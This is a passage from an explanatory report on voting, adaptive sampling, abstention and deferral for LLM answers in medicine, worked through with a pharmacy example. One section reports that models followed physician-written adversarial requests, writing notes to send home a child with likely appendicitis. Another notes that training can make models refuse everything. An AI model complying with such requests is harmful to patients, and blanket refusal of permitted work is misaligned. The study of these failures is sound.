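At OpenAI's list prices, one call to GPT-6 Astra costs about as much as 45 calls to GPT-5.6 Luna. Paying for 45 Luna votes is worthwhile only for cases where Luna already gives the right answer more often than any wrong one.

Frohn's grading experiment allows a direct comparison. Each seven-vote cost below is seven times the cost of a single call at March 2026 prices.

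| Purchase | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning, one call | $0.27 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning, seven votes | $1.89 | 0.761 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning, one call | $1.91 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning, one call | $3.88 | 0.794 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning, one call | $3.95 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning, seven votes | $22.54 | 0.714 |

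For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning helped more than a majority vote over seven samples and cost less than a fifth as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than all the other models. A higher price didn't guarantee better grading. Without reasoning, a single call to GPT-5.4 cost 12 times as much as one to Nano but agreed less with the human graders.

The older models in Mirzaei's tests show a similar pattern. On GSM8K, a single answer from the 7-billion-parameter model was right 90.1% of the time, and a majority vote over 16 answers from the 3-billion-parameter model was right 89.0% of the time. On MATH-500, voting with the smaller model was slightly more accurate, at 69.3% to 67.9%. The computation needed is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so voting took about seven times as much on both benchmarks.

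*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues in which small models with more samples matched larger ones. Whether this holds depends on the task, so a hospital would have to test both a small model with more samples and a larger model on its own past cases. The comparison should include different reasoning settings as well as different models.

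### Stopping when the lead is large enough

Taking the same number of votes on every question wastes money on the easy ones. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* proves that a limited budget reduces error more when difficult questions get more of the samples. Difficulty isn't known beforehand, but the software can stop sampling early when the votes clearly favor one answer, as MAKER did once an answer led by three votes.

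Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way:

1. Draw a sample and add its answer to the count.
2. Estimate how likely it is that the leading answer would still lead after many more samples.
3. Stop if this probability is high enough, such as 95%. Otherwise draw another sample, up to a fixed maximum.

With two possible answers, a simple version of step 2 starts by treating every split in the model's answers as equally likely. The software then stops sampling after four matching votes, or at 6 to 1 if one vote differs. At 5 to 3, the leading answer has only a 75% chance of being the one the model gives more often, so sampling continues.

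Loo reports that Adaptive-Consistency used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than a fixed vote and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. In the pharmacy, if voting stopped after five votes for 900 of the 1,000 prescriptions and went on to 64 for the other 100, the bill would fall from $2,560 to $436.

Newer versions use more information from each sample. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence in each answer, and reports costs up to 70% below those of a vote with a fixed number of samples on GSM8K, with no loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns at the end of each chain, rather than only the sampled answer.

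Adaptive sampling saves money but takes longer, because each decision to continue depends on the votes so far. If a call takes ten seconds, 12 calls in sequence take two minutes. Sending the calls in groups of four would cut this to about 30 seconds but add a few unnecessary samples.

Frequent checking also makes it easier to stop on a lucky run. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its first four votes match one time in eight, and checking after every later vote creates more opportunities for a misleading lead. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, present a rule whose error guarantee holds however often the software checks. CITE tests whether one chosen answer is the model's single most common answer:

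1. Before sampling, choose the answer to test and an acceptable chance ε of certifying it falsely.
2. After each sample, compare the chosen answer with its closest rival. The comparison works like a series of bets that start with $1. A vote for the chosen answer multiplies the money by 1 + λ, a vote for the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, and other votes leave it unchanged. CITE averages the results over several values of λ between 0 and 1.
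3. Calculate a cautious lower limit for the chosen answer's probability, and an upper limit for any answer that hasn't appeared yet.
4. Stop when the bets have reached 3/ε dollars and the lower limit exceeds the upper limit. Otherwise draw another sample.

If ε is 5%, the bets have to reach $60. With λ = 0.5, a count of 12 to 1 gives 1.5¹² × 0.5, or about $65, which is enough. A count of 5 to 3 gives 95 cents. If the rival is at least as common as the chosen answer, the bets gain nothing on average, and their chance of ever reaching $60 is at most one in 60. Each of the two limits in step 3 also has at most a one in 60 chance of failing, so the total risk is at most three in 60, or 5%.

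The limit on unseen answers matters when there are many possible answers, as with doses. After 12 samples, CITE still allows an unseen answer to have a probability of up to about 35%.

On a set of emergency-room cases, CITE certified the chosen answer at least 98% of the time for one Qwen3 model, after about 12 samples on average. It needs many more samples when the answers are close, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead. A lead of 4 percentage points takes about 100 times as many samples as a lead of 40. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, CITE needed 234 samples on average.

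Ota and colleagues stress that the certificate concerns the model's most common answer, which may be false. The calculations use only vote counts, not information about the patient or the drugs, so CITE certifies an error faster the more consistently the model repeats it. If the pharmacy's model misses an interaction in 95% of samples, CITE will quickly certify "no dangerous interaction", and the certificate will be valid even though the answer is wrong.

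The guarantee also requires the pharmacy to choose the answer before seeing the votes it will count. The software could use a few preliminary samples to find the likely leader, discard them, and start the test with new ones.

### Costs that don't appear on the bill

On the 50 prescriptions that the model gets wrong in 95% of its samples, 64 votes typically split about 61 to 3 in favor of the wrong answer. If the pharmacist doesn't look further because of that margin, the pharmacy pays for the extra samples and the error becomes harder to catch.

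Votes also take longer to audit. By Anthropic's estimate, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 64 chains of 1,000 tokens come to 48,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read. A reviewer who reads only one chain won't know whether the others reached the same answer for different, possibly wrong, reasons.

The graphs in *Reasoning Consensus* may be more useful for audits than for improving accuracy. Parulekar and colleagues had 18 people look for the central step behind the majority's answer and the point where two answers diverged. Participants were right 82% of the time with either graphs or vote tallies, but the median time per question was 3.4 minutes with graphs and 5.1 with tallies. At Opus 5.5's output price, the extra tokens would cost about a dollar per question. At $60 an hour for a pharmacist's time, the 1.7 minutes saved are worth $1.70, so the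 graph would pay for itself only on prescriptions that someone reviews.

Money spent on votes also can't be spent on other checks. Going from 16 votes to 64 costs $1,920 per 1,000 prescriptions in the example and leaves all 50 of the consistently wrong prescriptions uncorrected. At the same hourly rate, that money would pay for 32 hours of a pharmacist's time, which could go to labeling past cases and finding the interactions that the model keeps missing. Once the pharmacy knows about such an error, it can add a rule to catch it on every later prescription, whereas it has to pay for votes again each time.

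## How do abstention and deferral control risk?

A pharmacy can also reduce errors by letting its software decline some prescriptions (abstention) or pass them to a pharmacist (deferral). Researchers study both under the name selective prediction. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces it to papers Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

### Chow's rule

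Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs E, and declining costs D. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, giving it costs qE on average. The system should therefore answer only if

qE < D, or equivalently q < D/E.

The total loss is the sum of the losses on each case, so choosing the action with the lower loss on every case minimizes the total. This is Chow's rule, which Chow (1970) developed for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

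The two mistakes in a pharmacy have different costs, so the rule gives two limits. Suppose a pharmacist's review costs $5, releasing a dangerous prescription does $5,000 of harm on average, and holding back a harmless one costs $20. If p is the probability that the prescription is dangerous, the expected cost is $5,000 × p for releasing it and $20 × (1 − p) for holding it back. The software should release it if p is below 0.1%, hold it back if p is above 75%, and otherwise ask the pharmacist. If one prescription in 50 is dangerous, the evidence must lower the risk from 2% to 0.1% before the software releases a prescription without review.

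Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases that the system declines at each limit on q. Raising the limit from 1.0% to 1.1% lets in only cases that are wrong about 1% of the time, so 500 more cases add about five errors. This calculation needs no answer key, but it depends on accurate values of q. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow's solutions apply when the underlying probabilities are fully known. The share of votes for an answer isn't such a probability, so the pharmacy can't put it directly into the formula.

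Costs can be as hard to estimate as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where the costs of mistakes and handovers are both difficult to quantify. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's approach alongside two others, in which the user sets either an acceptable error rate or the share of cases to answer.

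### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

Selective risk is the error rate among the answers that the system gives:

selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given.

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. To draw one, a developer ranks past cases by a confidence score, tries each possible threshold, and records the coverage and the error rate among the answered cases. The score only has to rank cases well, so it doesn't have to be a probability.

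The earlier example of 1,000 prescriptions, with 850 easy cases, 100 even splits and 50 consistent errors, shows one shape such a curve can take. The software takes eight samples for each prescription and answers only if enough of them agree.

| Matching samples required, out of 8 | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 86 | 8.9% |
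| 6 | 92.4% | 64 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 85.6% | 51 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 59.8% | 34 | 5.6% |

Requiring at least seven of the eight samples to match, instead of setting no minimum, sends 144 prescriptions to the pharmacist and prevents 49 errors. Requiring all eight to match sends another 258 but prevents only 17 more errors, because the model repeats most of the remaining errors as consistently as its right answers. The flatter the curve of errors prevented against prescriptions reviewed, the larger the share of the pharmacist's reviews spent on answers that were already right.

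El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a system can avoid all errors by declining some cases, provided the true rule is on a finite list of candidates. The system finds every rule on the list that fits the training examples perfectly, and answers only when all of these rules agree. The true rule is one of them, so a unanimous answer must be correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other error-free strategy can answer more cases. If the list is infinite, however, guaranteeing zero errors can force the system to decline every case. Unanimous agreement among language models doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because none of the models has to be right every time.

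### How a threshold gets a guarantee

A threshold that did well on past cases may have been lucky. Suppose a pharmacy wants at most 2% of its software's answers to be wrong. It can allow for luck as follows:

1. Fix the model, the prompt and a short list of candidate thresholds.
2. Run the system on past prescriptions with confirmed answers, which nobody has used to develop it. This is the calibration set.
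3. For each threshold, count how many answers the system would have given (n) and how many were wrong (k).
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
5. Discard every threshold with a bound above 2%. Of those that remain, use the one with the highest coverage. If none remain, the pharmacy can't certify the target with this model and these cases.

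The upper bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n,j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, with the sum running over j from 0 to k,

where δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. Each threshold is another opportunity for a lucky result, so the pharmacy divides δ among them. With three thresholds, an overall δ of 5% and 1,000 past prescriptions, the results might be:

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
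|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Medium | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Loose | 800 | 14 | 1.75% | 3.0% |

The pharmacy would choose the medium threshold. The loose one met the target on past cases, but its true error rate could be as high as 3%.

Strict targets require a lot of data. Even if the system makes no errors, certifying a 2% error rate at a single threshold takes 149 answers, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The pharmacy also has to choose the right error rate to control. If one prescription in 50 is dangerous, software that releases everything is wrong only 2% of the time. A more useful target would limit the share of dangerous prescriptions that the software releases, but collecting the 149 dangerous prescriptions needed to certify a 2% limit would take about 7,450 past cases.

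*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a general method that can control several such error rates at once. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and it uses only thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. The pharmacy can avoid dividing δ among the thresholds if it sets the testing order beforehand, usually starting with the safest. It then tests each threshold with the full δ and stops at the first one for which the data don't reject the hypothesis.

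Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a guarantee of this kind on image classifiers, using the network's highest output as the confidence score and a δ of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered every one. With an error limit of 1%, it answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

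Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied the same procedure to seven open language models, using semantic entropy over ten samples as the score. They split each set of questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows results for four of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

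| Model | Errors when answering everything | Coverage with a 10% limit | Coverage with a 5% limit | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 86.5% | 66.1% | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 27.1% | 60.8% | 39.1% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 24% | 62.3% | 17.6% | 34 of 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 13.2% | 4.1% | 86 of 100 |

Llama made more errors than the small Qwen model but could answer over twice as many questions under the 5% limit, probably because its score ranked its most confident answers better. A hospital that compared the two on accuracy alone would choose Qwen, the model that can answer fewer questions within that limit.

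In the 14 splits where Vicuna-13B passed at 5%, its average error rate on the test half was 5.5%, above the limit. This can happen because the guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad threshold, not how often a threshold that passes is bad. When most attempts fail, the few that pass are more likely to have passed by luck. The two halves also came from one fixed set of questions, so an unusually easy calibration half left harder questions for the test half.

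Dong and Shinnou's proof also divides δ among the thresholds, but their experiments used the full δ for each one. They justified this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. That justification requires stopping at the first failure, but their published algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes. A hospital should divide δ among the thresholds, as in the proof.

### Conformal abstention

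Another method controls a different error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those that the system declines. On a calibration set of n questions, their method finds the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 999 questions and a limit of 2%, the system may give up to 19 wrong answers. If it answers only 500 of the questions, those 19 errors make up 3.8% of its answers. A pharmacist who relies on the answers would care about the 3.8%, so anyone who reads "2% risk" needs to know which rate it describes.

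This guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a worse threshold. With a 2% limit, the basic guarantee still allows up to a 10% chance that the true rate reaches 20%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer stricter versions that hold with high probability.

One abstention method scores each answer by how many of the model's other samples match it, as judged by the model itself, and withholds answers that score below a threshold. In tests with Gemini Pro, the method kept the error rate within the chosen limit. Errors that the model repeats across samples also score high, so the method has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and it then withholds many correct answers too.

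### What happens when the cases change

These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set, and that the model and its settings stay the same. Statistically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Suppose 90% of the software's answers during calibration concerned routine prescriptions, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% concerned patients on many drugs, with an error rate of 10%. The overall error rate was 1.9%. The pharmacy then starts to supply a nursing home, and answers about patients on many drugs rise to 40% of the total. The overall error rate rises to 4.6%, although nobody has changed the model or the threshold.

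A model's confidence score may not fall on unfamiliar cases, which would limit the protection it offers. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes Maximin Lange of King's College London, who saw models make recommendations for patients from contexts outside their training with the same confidence score as for textbook cases. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A threshold calibrated in cardiology may therefore fail in obstetrics, and a guarantee that holds overall can hide poor results in one department.

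The pharmacy could calibrate separate thresholds for routine and complex patients, if it has enough past cases of each. It could also have pharmacists check a random sample of the answers the software gave without review, because checking only deferred cases would never reveal an increase in confident errors.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, but a person who takes over a case can also be wrong. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which the decision to hand over a case depends on both the model's confidence and how well the person is likely to do.

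Suppose half of the pharmacy's difficult cases involve kidney disease and half involve rare drugs:

| Type of case | Model is right | Pharmacist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 85% | 95% |
| Rare drugs | 70% | 60% |

The model and the pharmacist would each get 77.5% of these cases right alone. Deferring whenever the model's confidence is below 80% sends the rare-drug cases to the pharmacist and leaves the kidney patients to the model, which lowers accuracy to 72.5%. Sending the kidney patients to the pharmacist and leaving the rare-drug cases to the model raises accuracy to 82.5% with the same number of reviews.

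Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formalize the rule for deferring. If a mistake by the model and a mistake by the expert are equally harmful, the system should defer when the expert is more likely to be right on the case than the model's best answer. They train a single classifier that has "defer" as an extra possible answer. The training data must include both the expert's decision and the right answer for each case. A hospital would have to collect these decisions, and collect more when its staff change.

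The right answer can be uncertain even when a person decides. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers to medical questions were correct. Agreement between pairs of physicians was moderate to substantial, with an average kappa of 0.612. The physicians were given a reference answer, so they might agree less on cases without one. When the right answer is uncertain, deferral helps only if the judgment that replaces the model's is better, and that judgment is uncertain too.

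### Evidence from clinics

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to defer to a clinician. It uses only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis from each past case to find the score ranges in which the AI has been more reliable than clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested it on past British mammograms. Compared with the usual reading by two people, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the test replayed old cases, it doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they knew they were being sent only the doubtful ones.

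A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more cautious use of AI on live patients. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported the first results for about 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*:

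| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The later results, from 2026, examined whether the lighter workload let more cancers through. Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The trial supports using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets. It didn't test leaving cases to the software alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists could also see where the software had marked suspicious areas.

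When a system defers to a person, what that person sees also affects their decision. In a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone didn't protect them from the wrong advice.

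This is a serious problem for deferral, because the software refers the cases where its answer is most likely to be wrong. The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how physicians would have done with no advice. Even so, a pharmacy would be wise to have the pharmacist record a judgment before seeing the model's answer. The same applies to random checks of the software's confident answers, since a reviewer who has already seen the answer may repeat its mistake.

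### Models rarely decline by themselves

The methods above apply a threshold from outside the model. It is simpler to tell the model to say when it can't answer, but models are bad at this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science.

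Several 2026 studies test whether models abstain in medicine by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) added the option "I abstain" and described the decision as critical to safety. Models still rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra et al., 2026) instead removed key details from the questions. Offering an explicit option to abstain made models more cautious than removing the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

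In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) also tested whether instructions help. They told five models to abstain if no option was right, and then added a safety prompt that encouraged them to hold back when uncertain. The table shows how often the models answered anyway. The adversarial requests are 191 messages that physicians wrote to draw out unsafe advice.

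| Model | Exam questions with no right option | Same, with safety prompt | Adversarial requests | Same, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% | 82% |

The prompt helped every model, but none became dependable. Grok 3 improved the most on the exam questions but lost accuracy on questions that did have a right answer, while the other four lost only about one point on those. Opus was the worst of the five on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial requests, so a test in one format may not predict behavior in another.

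One adversarial request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Opus wrote the notes with or without the safety prompt, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the likely diagnosis. On ordinary patient questions, the models were fairly careful when the situation sounded urgent, but when a question sounded harmless and lacked necessary details, they gave specific advice 73% to 96% of the time. A routine antibiotic request that doesn't mention the patient's blood thinner is one such question. These figures are somewhat uncertain because other language models graded the open-ended replies, and AI companies have since released newer models.

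Models also rarely abstain when grading answers. Philipp and colleagues let physicians and models abstain when they couldn't judge an answer. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder, while seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of judgments.

The usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points and abstaining still earns nothing, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right, which is the threshold Chow's rule gives. But *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) cites work by Che and colleagues in which training that rewarded abstention could make a model refuse to answer anything.

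### Asking before deferring

Declining also doesn't show whether the record lacks a fact that someone could easily supply or the case needs a clinician's judgment. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let models request one more piece of information before deciding or deferring. They tested 50 synthetic patients, each at four stages of record completeness. Three recent models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, given the same information, didn't all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Replacing one model with another could therefore suddenly change the workload of a hospital's staff.

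Yang and Wu compared Qwen's results under this system with its results under one that could only decide or abstain. The new options prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses made under the simpler system, but also 43 of the 105 correct ones. Of the 63 abstentions, 15 became correct diagnoses. Overall, Qwen made significantly fewer correct diagnoses by itself, and its rate of wrong ones hardly changed.

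Qwen was also poor at judging when it needed more information. It asked for more in half of the cases where it already had the full record. It reached a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time when it could choose which fact to see and 38.1% when the researchers revealed a random fact, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no answer key for when a model should defer, so it can't show how many of the lost diagnoses a careful clinician would have wanted to review.

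### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Declining uncertain cases can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a minority group, and then answers only when it is confident:

| Group | Accuracy when answering everyone | Patients answered when confident | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 patients) | 90% | 700 | 98% |
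| Minority (100 patients) | 60% | 40 | 50% |
| All patients | 87% | 740 | 95.4% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy by more than eight points. For the minority group, accuracy falls by ten points because the threshold removes two thirds of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones. Minority patients also have to wait for a review much more often.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested five image and text datasets, including chest X-rays, and found this effect. Abstention often widened existing accuracy gaps, and for some groups it lowered accuracy. It helped all groups more evenly when the researchers first trained the model to be about equally accurate on each. In *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021), Lee, Bu and colleagues proposed training the model so that a given confidence score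 means the same thing for every group. Both remedies need data that identify patients' groups, at least during training.

An overall error guarantee would not reveal the problem in the table. A hospital would have to draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each group, and small groups may have too few cases for a useful confidence bound. Sending more minority patients to clinicians could still help those patients if the clinicians are more accurate than the model, but it would harm them if the clinicians underestimate their symptoms.

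### When review is scarce or slow

In the earlier example, requiring seven matching samples out of eight sends 144 of 1,000 prescriptions to a pharmacist. At five minutes each, the reviews take 12 hours. Requiring all eight samples to match raises the total to 33.5 hours. If the pharmacy handles 1,000 prescriptions a day and has one pharmacist with eight hours for reviews, even the looser rule creates a backlog. The pharmacist must hurry or leave patients waiting, and both undermine the assumption that deferred cases are safe.

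Chow's rule can account for this because the cost of declining includes the delay. If a long queue raises that cost from $5 to $15, the limit for releasing a prescription without review rises from a 0.1% chance of danger to 0.3%. The pharmacy would accept more risk on each prescription to reduce delays. If it finds 0.3% unacceptable, it needs more pharmacists or a better model, since lowering the threshold would lengthen the delays again.

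Waiting is also riskier for some patients than for others. Someone with a mild infection can usually wait until morning for a pharmacist to check whether an antibiotic is safe to take with a blood thinner. For someone with a dangerous infection, a night without treatment may be a greater risk than the bleeding that the two drugs could cause together, so the software should call a clinician at once instead of adding the case to the queue.

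## Does voting or deferral prevent more harm on the same cases?

When all the samples agree, majority voting and deferral both return the shared answer, so neither catches a unanimous error. When the samples split, majority voting returns the most common answer, while deferral hands the case to a person. Deferral therefore prevents more errors if the person is more accurate than the majority on those split cases.

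### Two policies on the same agent runs

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, applied voting and deferral to the same data. The data came from agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools. Each agent could search ten paragraphs by title, read one in full, or give its final answer. Four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each, for 8,000 runs. Mehta then repeatedly drew three runs per question and scored them under each policy.

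| Model | Single run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by two points at most. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

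Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to systematic errors. An agent that searches for the wrong person early bases every later step on what it finds. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its ten runs took at most two different routes, compared with 25% for Llama, the model that gained most from voting. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the repeated answers marked wrong were right in substance, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

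Using five runs instead of three can reduce the number of answers a person has to review. Claude was right 87.8% of the time when at least four of five runs agreed, the same as when all three of three runs agreed, but coverage rose from 61.8% to 67.3%. Mehta estimates that three runs cost between 3 and 15 cents, so two more would cost at most 10 cents per question and spare a person about one review in every 18 questions.

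### Accuracy on answered cases and on all cases

GPT-5 was right on 88.1% of its unanimous answers and 80.1% of its majority votes. These figures cover different sets of questions, so the eight-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of deferral. GPT-5 answered unanimously on 55 of every 100 questions, and majority voting gives the same answers to those, with the same 88.1% accuracy. Majority voting has lower overall accuracy because it also answers the other 45, and gets about 70% of those right.

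GPT-5's unanimous answers are wrong 11.9% of the time, which is their selective risk. These errors make up 6.6% of all questions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this second figure generalized risk. Neither figure includes the outcomes of declined cases, so a system that declined every case would have a generalized risk of zero.

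A fair comparison counts every error on every case, including the reviewer's. The next table does this for Mehta's results, assuming the reviewer errs on 5% of cases. In the last column, the reviewer answers the same number of questions, chosen at random, and the majority vote decides the rest.

| Errors per 100 questions | Majority of three | Split votes go to the reviewer | Random questions go to the reviewer |
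|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.4 | 9.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.9 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.7 | 19.0 | 19.7 |

Deferral beats voting for all four models, but much of the benefit comes from adding an accurate reviewer. For GPT-5, reviewing randomly chosen questions would remove 6.7 errors per 100 questions, and reviewing those with split votes instead would remove another 4.4. For Gemini, choosing questions with split votes is barely better than choosing at random.

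### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose the pharmacy's model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about prescriptions. It is right in 95% of its samples on 700 easy cases, in 60% on 200 uncertain cases, and in 10% on 100 misleading cases. The binomial formula gives the following averages, rounded to whole cases:

| Type of case | Errors with one sample | Errors with a majority of five | Errors when all five agree | Cases with a split vote |
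|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35 | 1 | 0 | 158 |
| Uncertain | 80 | 63 | 2 | 182 |
| Misleading | 90 | 99 | 59 | 41 |
| Total | 205 | 163 | 61 | 382 |

Voting removes nearly all the errors on easy cases and adds nine on misleading ones. If the pharmacy instead accepts only unanimous answers, the software handles 618 cases and gets 61 wrong, nearly all on misleading cases. The other 382 go to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist errs on 5% of them, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 80.

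Deferral prevents 83 more errors than voting and takes 382 reviews, or about 4.6 reviews per additional error prevented. Deferral is the better policy if an error costs more than 4.6 reviews, which is about $23 at $5 per review.

The pharmacy can also choose a threshold between these two. Each figure in the last column compares a policy with the one above it:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors | Additional reviews per additional error prevented |
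|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 0 | 163 | |
| Defer unless at least four of five agree | 139 | 116 | 2.9 |
| Defer unless all five agree | 382 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Review every case | 1,000 | 50 | 20.5 |

If one error is as bad as five reviews, the best policy is to defer unless at least four samples agree. If the two kinds of error are unequally harmful, as the previous section assumed, the pharmacy would need more samples to agree before releasing a prescription than before holding one back.

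### Worse reviewers and more misleading cases

The advantage of deferral depends on how often the reviewer errs. If the reviewer is wrong on a share e of the deferred cases, total errors are about 61 + 382e. At a 10% error rate, the total is 99, and the pharmacy needs 5.9 reviews to prevent one error. At 20%, the total is 137, and preventing one error takes 14.7 reviews. The majority vote is wrong on 26.8% of the split cases, so deferral is worse than voting if the reviewer errs more often than that.

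A reviewer's usual error rate may understate their errors on deferred cases, because cases that divide a model's samples can also divide people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) collected three to five human opinions on which reply was better in each pair of chatbot replies. On average, 90.2% of people agreed with the human majority on pairs that their software was confident enough to judge, compared with 81.5% on pairs that it did not judge.

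The result also depends on the number of misleading cases. The next table keeps the 200 uncertain cases and the 5% reviewer but replaces easy cases with misleading ones. In the last row, the model gets the misleading cases wrong in every sample.

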